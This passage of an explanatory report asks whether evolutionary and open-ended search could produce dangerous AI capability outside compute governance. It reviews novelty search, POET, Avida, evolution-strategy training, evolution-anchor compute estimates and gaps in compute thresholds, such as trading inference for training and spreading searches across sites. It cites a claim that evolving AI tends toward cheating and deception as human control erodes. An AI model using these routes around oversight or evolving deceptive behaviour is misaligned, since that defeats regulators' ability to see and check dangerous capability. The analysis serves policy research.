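# Could open-ended evolutionary search produce dangerous AI capability outside compute governance?

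## What are open-ended search and compute governance, and how could one escape the other?

In evolutionary search, a computer program tries to solve a problem by making many slightly different attempts, scoring them, keeping the better ones and varying those again. Open-ended search is a related but more ambitious method that aims to keep finding new things, with no final target. Compute governance is AI policy that works through hardware. "Compute" means the computing power spent on a task. The most capable AI systems have needed enormous amounts of it, so governments can oversee them by tracking chips and data centres and by placing legal duties on the largest projects.

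Compute governance assumes that powerful AI comes from a small number of very large training runs. If open-ended search could produce a dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks, with fewer chips or by using them in ways the rules overlook, a regulator could watch every large training run and still miss the danger.

### How evolutionary search works

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a toy version of evolutionary search in the 1980s. The goal is the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters. Each character can be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. A computer that guessed ten million strings a second would need around 10^33 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

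The evolutionary version starts from one random string, in which about one character will be right by luck. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Vary.** Copy the string, say 100 times, with a small chance of changing each character.
2. **Score.** Count how many characters in each copy match the target.
3. **Select.** Keep the best copy and go back to step 1.

Dawkins's program reached its 28-character target phrase in 43 generations. At 100 copies a generation, that would be 4,300 strings. It needed so few because it tends to keep each correct character once it has it, so it never has to find all 28 at once.

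The mutation operator is whatever produces a changed candidate from an old one. In the toy example it is a random edit, while in newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites a piece of code. The evaluator is the program that scores the candidates. The toy example's evaluator already contains the answer and gives credit for every correct letter, which is impossible when the search is for an undiscovered algorithm. A real evaluator has to test what a candidate does, for instance by running it and timing it, and a candidate that is one step from working may score no better than one that is far from working.

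The total compute a search uses is the number of candidates multiplied by the average compute needed to make and score each one. Making and scoring a candidate takes almost no compute for the weasel phrase, but it takes up most of the compute when every mutation requires a call to a large language model or every score requires a long physics simulation.

### What makes a search open-ended

Some searches have no fixed target. Novelty search, for example, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike anything seen before, on the theory that the intermediate steps to a hard solution are often odd and don't look like progress. This work grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, where researchers have long asked how evolution keeps innovating. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses "open-ended search" as the general term,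 whatever the algorithm, so it can include a neural network that learns in the ordinary way, by small adjustments to its weights.

The definition that matters most here comes from a Google DeepMind group, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, and later safety work such as *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it. A system is open-ended, for a given observer, if the artefacts it produces are both novel and learnable. An artefact can be a design, a proof, a strategy for a game. The observer watches artefacts arrive one after another and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's average error in predicting artefact number T after seeing only the first t. Then:

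- **Novelty** means that surprises never run out. For any t and any later artefact T, there is a still later artefact T′ that the observer, knowing only the first t, would predict worse: ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability** means that history helps. For any artefact T, an observer who has seen more of what came before it predicts it better: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails the novelty test because, once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, tomorrow's static is no harder to predict than today's. A television that switches between unrelated channels fails the learnability test because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. A research group passes both tests if its papers keep surprising a student in the field, but surprise that student less after reading the earlier papers.

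Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, though only in Go. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, kept gaining new skills for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. POET evolves obstacle terrains alongside the agents that must cross them, and will stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every terrain its encoding can describe. On this account, large language models trained on a fixed body of text do not qualify, because an observer who has modelled the text will no longer be surprised by what they produce.

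From there the group argues that superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition such a system performs a wide range of tasks better than any human can, so it has to produce solutions that humans have not. Training on more human text is unlikely to teach it how, because people seldom record how they make discoveries, and good data may soon run short. The system will have to make its own data by proposing ideas, testing them against some source of evidence and building on those that pass, roughly as scientists do. Language models supply a part that earlier open-ended systems lacked, because they have learned enough from human writing to suggest sensible variations and judge which results people would find interesting.

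Even if superhuman AI has to be open-ended, an open-ended system won't necessarily become superhuman AI (AlphaGo didn't), let alone do so with little compute. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to the definition itself, because a system can produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They instead consider how much information about its surroundings an agent needs to earn a given level of reward, and they count an environment as open-ended only if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. A row of 1,000 slot machines doesn't qualify, because about ten bits are enough to identify the best machine, however long the agent plays.

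Neither definition depends on whether a search is dangerous. A search that found one devastating computer virus and then stopped would be dangerous but not open-ended.

### Compute, and why regulators watch it

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, two orders of magnitude more. On the paper's figures for the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, one chip working at a realistic 30% of its peak speed would need about ten years to perform 10^23 FLOP and about ten thousand years to perform 10^26. A hundred such chips could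 do the smaller job in six weeks, while the larger one would take ten thousand chips about a year.

Training compute is the FLOP used to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the trained model. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips for a frontier model, but total inference compute can be large. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. If a search uses a language model to generate a million candidate programs and never changes the model's weights, all the FLOP used to run the model count as inference compute.

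Besides compute, AI development needs data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is much the easiest of these to govern, because it has four properties that the others mostly lack:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs an industrial building with cooling to match.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or a downloaded model.
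- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
- Few firms make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build.

The paper describes three uses for compute governance. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building what, for example by requiring cloud companies to report very large jobs. Compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin, serve this purpose. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The second use is allocation, which means influencing who gets chips through subsidies, export controls or a joint international project. The third is enforcing rules through the hardware, for example with chips that cannot link up into large clusters or that stop working when a licence expires. The paper describes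 these enforcement ideas as highly speculative.

In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to compute governance. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given level of capability. Specialised models can be dangerous at a small scale, which is why the American executive order of 2023 set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Regulators also have no reliable way to find somebody running a few copies of a finished model. Sastry and colleagues want small-scale computing left unregulated, to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users, so a search that fits on consumer hardware would fall outside the system even if it worked as intended.

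### The bypass argument

Written out as premises, the worry looks like this:

1. Search can produce dangerous capability.
2. It can do so with compute that the rules do not count, or that regulators cannot see.
3. No other control would stop it.

If all of these hold for the same search, it can produce dangerous capability that escapes oversight. That is hard to achieve, because a larger search is more likely to find something dangerous but also more likely to need a data centre that somebody will notice.

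The first premise covers both searches that somebody aims at a harmful goal and searches in which selection produces harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. An abstract on evolvable AI, reposted by The Living Library, makes a related distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the scoring and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating and deception, even in very simple systems. The abstract also argues that debates on AI safety have underrated the possibility of AI that evolves.

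Under the second premise, failing to count compute is a different problem from failing to detect it. The law may impose no duty on a company for running a search on ten thousand chips, even though that much compute is easy to detect. A hobbyist with a few gaming cards is hard to detect under any law.

The critics have a good case about how compute is counted. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the European, American and British approaches and finds that none of them ties an obligation to inference. This matters because training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically lets a developer cut training compute by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained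 with 10^26, but it would need much more compute per answer. They add that the substitution works only within limits, and that the estimates rest on experiments designed for other purposes.

It is less clear how well regulators can see what computation is being run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitoring tools can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns of computation, though these patterns may become more alike. Small systems are harder to regulate. Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that capabilities once confined to frontier systems have spread to models that need few resources, helped by compression and by software that lets a model work through a task in many steps.

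Even if compute rules fail, the argument still needs its third premise, because compute rules are only one of several safeguards. A company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers and cut them off, and safety tests can expose a dangerous ability however much compute it took to create. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference and finds that the underlying technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. The mechanisms work against users of low or medium skill when the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

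### Three routes

How doubtful each premise is depends on what kind of search one has in mind.

Evolution from scratch uses no pretrained model, so everything the system can do has to come from variation and selection. There would be no existing model to restrict and no model company to answer to, which would make this the most complete escape from compute governance if it worked. But it is doubtful that variation and selection alone could produce dangerous capability. AdA and POET are both limited by the simulated worlds that people built for them. Biological evolution did produce general intelligence, but it had a planet and about four billion years. A search on anything like that scale would also be hard to hide.

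Search on an existing model uses inference compute to get more out of a model that somebody has already trained. The obvious candidate is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The second premise looks fairly secure here, since the original developer has already done the heavy computing and the search adds only inference. The doubt is again about the first premise, this time over how much search adds to what the model could do anyway. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) gives evidence on both sides, from a set of visual puzzles called ARC. In a single attempt, small open models from the Qwen family solved at most 2.25% of the puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 8%. With search, an open model with 7 billion parameters (weights) beat GPT-4.1's single-attempt score. But the gains from search are typically logarithmic, so going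 from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and the underlying model limits what search can achieve.

The remaining route is search for better training methods, which aims to reduce the compute that a powerful model needs. Such savings are called algorithmic progress, which is already fast. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and search might speed this up. The first premise is not much in question, because ordinary training would produce the dangerous model. The second is doubtful, because finding a better method takes many trial runs, which also need chips, and somebody still has to train the final model.

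More efficient methods help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability, and a performance effect, where the best available performance also rises. As long as more compute still produces more capability, the developers with the most chips will probably reach a dangerous level first, in training runs large enough to be covered by the rules. Everyone else will reach it later, after a delay that depends on how quickly the methods improve and spread.

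## Could evolution without a pretrained model produce dangerous capability at an affordable cost?

Researchers have been evolving programs, robots and neural networks from scratch for decades, mostly on modest computers. They have produced ingenious but simple results, such as robots that find their way out of mazes, walkers that cross rough ground, and programs that do a little logic. Natural evolution did far better, but repeating it would take something like 10^41 FLOP, a million billion times the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American rules have used. A dangerous general intelligence is therefore out of reach this way unless somebody finds a search method that needs vastly less compute than natural evolution. Some narrow capabilities, though, already take little compute to evolve.

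### Searching for novelty

Most evolutionary searches score a candidate by how close it comes to a goal, which fails when the way to the goal first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. A search that rewarded pulling would never free the fingers. They call such problems deceptive and think ambitious goals are especially likely to pose them.

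Their alternative, novelty search, leaves the goal out of the scoring:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Find the k known behaviours closest to this one and average the distances to them. In symbols, the novelty score is ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. If k is 3 and the nearest stopping places are 2, 3 and 4 units away, the score is 3.
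3. If the score is above a set threshold, add the candidate to a permanent archive. The neighbours in step 2 come from this archive and from the current population, so returning to an old behaviour earns little.
4. Vary the highest-scoring candidates and start again.

The program checks candidates against the goal only to determine when to stop. For a two-legged robot, falling over in a new way earns a high score at first. Once the search has tried the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

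Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a point in a maze with dead ends. An evolving neural network steered each robot, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots. Some runs selected for novelty, some for stopping close to the goal, and some at random. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty search | Selection for closeness to the goal | Random selection |
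|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, compared with about 56,000 for goal-directed search. In the hard maze, goal-directed search was no better than picking parents at random, because robots rewarded for closeness to the goal kept crowding into dead ends near it. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found the same pattern in a separate set of mazes. In the most deceptive one, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in none.

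The bottom row of the table, where robots could leave the maze, is the most relevant to evolving dangerous capability. Those robots could be rewarded for novelty by stopping at new spots in the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search works when the environment leaves few ways to do something new without also learning something useful. Most computer programming is more like the open maze, because a program can do endless new things that are useless.

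Someone therefore has to choose a description of behaviour that filters out most of the useless variety. In the enclosed hard maze, Lehman and Stanley tried describing each robot only by its distance from the goal, so two robots in different places could count as the same. Novelty search then succeeded in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39.

For some tasks, a good description is easy to find. Security testers use programs called fuzzers, such as AFL, which alter input files at random and keep any file that makes the target software run code that no earlier file had reached. This method is close to novelty search, runs on an ordinary computer, and has found many flaws that an attacker could exploit. So evolution from scratch already helps with one potentially dangerous task, using too little compute for any compute rule to cover. However, a fuzzer finds inputs that make software crash, and turning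 a crash into a working attack takes further skill.

### Evolving many solutions, and the problems as well

Novelty search rewards new behaviours regardless of their quality, whereas quality-diversity search looks for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains with robot design. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots and wants to know how height and weight affect speed. The engineer divides height and weight into ranges to form a grid, and the algorithm tries to fill each cell with the fastest robot of that height and weight. It starts with some random designs, then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, mutates its robot, measures the offspring's speed, height and weight, and puts the offspring in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a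 slower robot.

A tall, heavy robot that is slower than a small one can still survive if it is the fastest in its own cell of the grid, and its descendants may later become the fastest in a different cell. Mouret and Clune report that the method often finds a better solution than searches that look only for the single best one, although they describe their experiments as preliminary. But the grid grows quickly as features are added. With ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and ten features make ten billion, so a person has to pick the few features that matter.

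Both methods keep the task fixed, but POET evolves the tasks too. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) starts with a two-legged walker on flat ground in a simple two-dimensional simulation. The algorithm keeps a population of pairs, each with an obstacle course and a walker that is learning to cross it. It mutates the courses to add gaps, stumps and rough ground, and keeps a new course if some current walker looks likely to master it after more practice. It also periodically tests walkers on other pairs' courses, and moves a walker to another course if it does better there than the walker already paired with that course.

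These transfers were essential. Wang and colleagues tried to train walkers directly on hard courses that POET had invented and solved. This failed, and so did training them on steadily harder versions leading up to the same courses. Useful skills had come from unrelated courses, in ways nobody could have planned. But the follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), reports that the original struggled to balance inventing new challenges with getting good at them.

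Wang and colleagues argue that tasks must change because no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics. By the same argument, POET will only ever produce walkers, because its only tasks are obstacle courses. To evolve an AI from scratch that can hack or do biology, someone would have to supply an environment where hacking or biology is possible and run it an enormous number of times. Hacking is easier because a search can run real software. A biological search would need either an accurate simulation of living things or a laboratory.

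### Worlds with no goal at all

Researchers in artificial life have tried to avoid choosing tasks. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1992, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for the resources of a virtual computer. Nobody scores the programs, but those that copy themselves more successfully leave more descendants. In several runs, parasites evolved that exploited other programs, the other programs evolved immunity, and new parasites followed. In PolyWorld, from 1994, agents with simple bodies in a two-dimensional landscape began to flock and forage without being programmed to.

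These worlds tend to produce less novelty over time. Lehman and Stanley report in their review of the field that Tierra and similar systems all struggle to keep producing novelty, and that innovation in PolyWorld also eventually seems to slow. They were arguing for a rival method, but AdA and POET, discussed in the previous section, fit the same pattern.

The philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues devised a test for this using what they call activity statistics. The test records how long each component of the population, such as a gene, stays in use, and compares this with a shadow version of the same world in which selection is random. A component that lasts much longer than anything in the shadow world is probably useful. If such components keep arriving and accumulating, the evolution counts as unbounded. A world called Geb passed, but Lehman and Stanley note that it came nowhere near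 the diversity or complexity of nature, so a world can evidently pass without producing anything impressive. Many researchers concluded that richer, more lifelike worlds were needed, and those take more compute per candidate.

The clearest experiment on how complex abilities evolve comes from Avida, a descendant of Tierra in which programs get extra running time for performing logic functions. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested whether evolution could produce programs that perform EQU, the hardest of nine such functions. A program performs EQU if it reads two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself.

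In 50 populations, programs earned rewards for all nine functions, with bigger rewards for harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, even though they tested more programs on average (about 21 million each, against 12 million). No particular simpler function was necessary. When any one or two of the eight simpler functions earned no reward, 34% of populations still evolved EQU.

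In the population that the team studied most closely, EQU also depended on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared. EQU arose after 110 earlier rounds of mutation in the winning line, and the last of those had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU.

Avida gives some support to the worry about evolution from scratch. On a cluster of 64 ordinary processors from around 2000, evolution found a complex function, EQU, after trying a tiny fraction of the about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the starting length. But a person wrote a program for EQU in 19 instructions, and the experiment depended on intermediate steps that were worth something on their own. To evolve a dangerous capability, somebody would have to know the intermediate steps or find an environment that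 happens to reward them.

### Evolving neural networks and learning algorithms

In 2017 two groups showed that evolution could handle much larger neural networks than those in the maze experiments. At OpenAI, Tim Salimans and colleagues revived a method called evolution strategies. It makes many copies of a network, adds a different random change to the weights of each, scores them all, and shifts the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

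new weights = old weights + (α / nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the random change to copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score, n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the changes and α is the step size. The group taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes by spreading the copies over more than a thousand processors. Wang and colleagues used the same method to train POET's walkers. At Uber, Felipe Such and colleagues evolved game-playing networks with over four million weights using an even simpler method that has mutation and selection but no averaging.

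Evolution is at a disadvantage because each run of a network yields one score, with no information about which weights helped. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, calculates a separate correction for every weight using about as much computation as a few runs. On Atari games, the evolutionary method used by Salimans and colleagues needed three to ten times as much playing experience as a standard method. Evolution has also been tested on much smaller networks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than 40,000 times as many as the Uber networks.

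The gap has since narrowed. EGGROLL, a method published in late 2025, makes evolution strategies practical for networks with billions of weights, and its developers used it to train a language model from scratch, starting with random weights instead of a pretrained model. But the network still learned from human writing, which supplies most of what natural evolution had to discover.

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, evolved the learning method instead of the network. Its candidates were short programs made of basic mathematical operations, scored by how well they learned to classify small images. Starting from empty programs, the search rediscovered two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and then some later refinements. This was striking because the search started with no description of a neural network, but people already had these methods, and the tasks were small.

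### The cost of repeating natural evolution

None of these experiments shows what evolution from scratch could do with vastly more compute. For that, forecasters have turned to the one known success. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of her six reference points, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. It has three inputs:

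| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds | about 600 million years, rounded |
| Animals alive at a given moment | 10^21 | the number of nematodes, which are tiny worms |
| Computation per animal | 10^4 FLOP per second | a nematode with about 7,500 synapses |

Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. It makes sense to use worms because there are so many of them that, on Cotra's figures, their total computation is about the same as that of all living humans (10^25 FLOP per second for the worms, against 7 × 10^24 for 7 billion people at 10^15 each). There were also no humans to count for most of the period.

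Repeating evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^15 times the 10^26 FLOP that ten thousand H100 chips perform in a year, at the rate given in the previous section. Doing it within a year would therefore take 10^19 chips, which would draw about 70,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had reached a similar conclusion by counting neurons. They estimate that the world's insects have about 10^24 neurons at any one time, multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, and calculate the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of those 10^25 neurons in one year. Their range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, but their own inputs imply about 10^34 at the low end. Over a year, or roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds, the corrected range gives a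 total of about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Even their published low figure gives 3 × 10^38 FLOP, which is three trillion times 10^26.

A third method, from Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimates how much computation the sunlight that Earth has received could have powered if every process were as efficient as a human body. The result is 2 × 10^40 FLOP, which they treat as an upper limit. All three methods rest on very rough numbers, but every estimate would have to be too high by at least twelve orders of magnitude for a repeat of evolution to fit under 10^26 FLOP.

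They might also be too low. Sempere (2022) points out in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that the anchor counts the computation in animals' brains but omits their environment, which a programmer would have to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt collect estimates of the extra computation, and these vary widely. Sempere's figures reach 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more, which is negligible compared with the anchor's 10^41, while one blogger's estimate for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules is 10^60.

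Evolving intelligence may not require all of that world. A commenter on Sempere's essay suggests that the AI could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. That seems right, but the artificial life experiments are a reason for caution, since simple worlds tended to stop producing anything new.

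### How much could a directed search save?

Natural selection favours whatever helps an organism leave descendants, and intelligence often doesn't. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die soon. Shulman and Bostrom list other ways evolution was inefficient as a search for intelligence: much of selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, mutations that have always been lethal kept turning up, and evolution got stuck in dead ends that a human engineer would notice and work around. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on the food supply, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of ability because it depends so much on luck.

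An engineer could avoid a lot of this by testing directly for reasoning and making the tests harder by small steps. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, that uncertainty covers every possible answer:

| Saving | Compute still needed | Compared with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 FLOP | 10^15 times as much |
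| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 FLOP | ten billion times as much |
| 10 orders | 10^31 FLOP | 100,000 times as much |
| 15 orders | 10^26 FLOP | equal |
| 25 orders | 10^16 FLOP | a ten-billionth |

The bottom row's figure of 10^16 FLOP is surely too low. A single H100 performs that many in about half a minute, so if it were enough, somebody would have evolved a human-level mind by accident years ago. Cotra uses the same reasoning to rule out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and to discount those between 10^23 and 10^27, because companies could have afforded that much compute and would have profited from the result. The argument is weaker for evolution than for AI in general, because companies have put their largest budgets into gradient descent. There is no public record of anyone using 10^26 FLOP on evolution from scratch, so nobody knows what it would produce.

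AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, is direct evidence that engineers can beat evolution by a wide margin. It took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which by Cotra's accounting is less than one second of evolutionary history, yet it plays a complicated game that no jellyfish could. Cotra gives only a 10% probability that transformative AI would need roughly the compute of the evolution anchor, about 80% that less would be enough, and the remaining 10% that it would need more. Later events suggest that her estimates as a whole were too high. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her central forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

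But these reductions in compute came from abandoning evolution from scratch. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games and adjusted its weights by gradient descent. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The rapid progress since 2020 is good evidence that powerful AI can be built with far less than 10^41 FLOP, but very little evidence that variation and selection can produce it without human data and gradient descent. A developer who uses both is doing ordinary training, which compute thresholds were designed to count.

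Any relevant reduction in compute would therefore have to come from better-designed selection alone. Smaller populations and cleaner tests might plausibly reduce the compute needed by several orders of magnitude. A reduction of fifteen orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, and nothing in Avida, POET or the maze experiments suggests a way to achieve it.

### Was Earth just lucky?

All the estimates so far assume that a second run of evolution would succeed. Its success on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had evolved there. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If the chance of success per planet is p, a programmer should expect to need about 1/p attempts, and the compute required becomes 10^41/p FLOP. A one-in-a-million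 chance would raise the total to 10^47 FLOP.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour theories on which more observers like you exist. If intelligence arises on one planet in ten, there will be a hundred million times as many such observers as if it arises on one in a billion, so you should favour the first theory by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers like you. Every one of them lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so the bare fact of success favours neither theory, and you have to look at the details.

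The history of animal intelligence is moderately encouraging for evolutionary search. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, as did crows and elephants on their own later branches. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors succeeded, so getting from a worm to a clever animal probably isn't very hard. But crow brains may work in a way that wouldn't scale up to human intelligence, or all these animals may have inherited some lucky feature from the worm.

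The timing of human evolution also gives evidence about how many hard steps intelligence required. Suppose it needed n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then proportional to t^n, so on the rare planets that succeed, the last step tends to come late. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, with roughly 1.1 billion years of habitable time left. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish this early is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about one in five, and it falls with each extra step. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, with at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The model doesn't limit how hard each step was.

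A programmer can start with artificial neurons, so any luck involved in the origin of life and of complex cells wouldn't matter. Only the luck after nervous systems appeared would, and that is where the octopus evidence is most reassuring. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil that observer selection adds up to six orders of magnitude to the anchor. If it added the full six, a search would need savings of 21 orders of magnitude, rather than 15, to fit under 10^26 FLOP.

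### What compute controls can and can't catch

Evolving general intelligence from scratch would take more chips than exist, and a regulator who tracks chips wouldn't need to know which algorithm they were running. Progress is unlikely to change this soon. The previous section cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that pace, a reduction of 15 orders of magnitude would take about 33 years, and the estimate is for ordinary training, so evolution from scratch may not improve as quickly. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom thought that even another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, would not be enough for a straightforward repeat of evolution.

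Evolution strategies set a model's weights, as gradient descent does, so the FLOP they use are training compute in the same sense. A search like Avida is harder to classify because it evolves programs that have no weights.

A large evolutionary search could be harder to detect than ordinary training because candidates don't need to communicate with each other while the evaluator scores them. Mouret and Clune describe a version of MAP-Elites that sends batches of candidates to many networked computers, and the processors in Salimans's experiments exchanged little more than scores. Ordinary training of a large model needs fast connections between chips, which is one reason it happens in big data centres. An evolutionary search could instead be spread over many small sites. One enforcement idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss, chips that can't be linked into large clusters, would do little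 to stop such a search. The search would still need the same total number of chips, so controls on who buys them would still apply.

Compute controls offer almost no protection against the evolution of narrow capabilities. If a task has an automatic test that takes little compute and gives credit for partial progress, as finding crashes in software does, a search can succeed on a laptop. This was true long before anyone proposed compute governance. The extent of the risk depends on how many dangerous tasks have tests like that, and for most of them nobody knows how to reward the early steps. Someone with a laptop and bad intentions would do better to start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from human writing what many of those steps look like.

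## How does evolutionary search with language models work, and what has it found?

Most random changes to a computer program break it, which is one reason evolution from scratch wastes so much compute. A language model has learned from a lot of human code, so its edits are far more likely to run, and they can target a specific improvement, such as replacing a slow method with a faster one. Since 2023, search systems that use language models have set records in mathematics and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These systems need a trained model and an evaluator that can score candidates automatically with little compute. People still choose the problem and write the evaluator.

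### Why a language model makes better edits

Genetic programming, the traditional way to evolve programs, replaces a random piece of a program with a randomly generated one. *Satori-SWE* (2025) points out that random edits in ordinary programming languages often fail outright, for instance because the new code uses a variable that doesn't exist. Many of the edits that do run are useless, because they are made without regard to what the code is for.

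In 2022 Joel Lehman, one of the inventors of novelty search, and colleagues showed that a language model could serve as the mutation operator, a method they called evolution through large models. Code models learn partly from records of how programmers changed their programs, so their edits resemble a person's. Combined with MAP-Elites, the method produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs for simulated walking robots, although the original model had seen no such programs in training. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) tested a simpler version, in which a model receives a few parent programs and writes a similar one. With a model of 6 billion parameters, about 30% of the offspring were valid robots.

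*EvoMO-SR* (2026) compares a language model's edits with random ones in a system that evolves equations to fit data. With random edits and the rest of the search unchanged, the equations were less accurate on two sets of data from oscillating systems.

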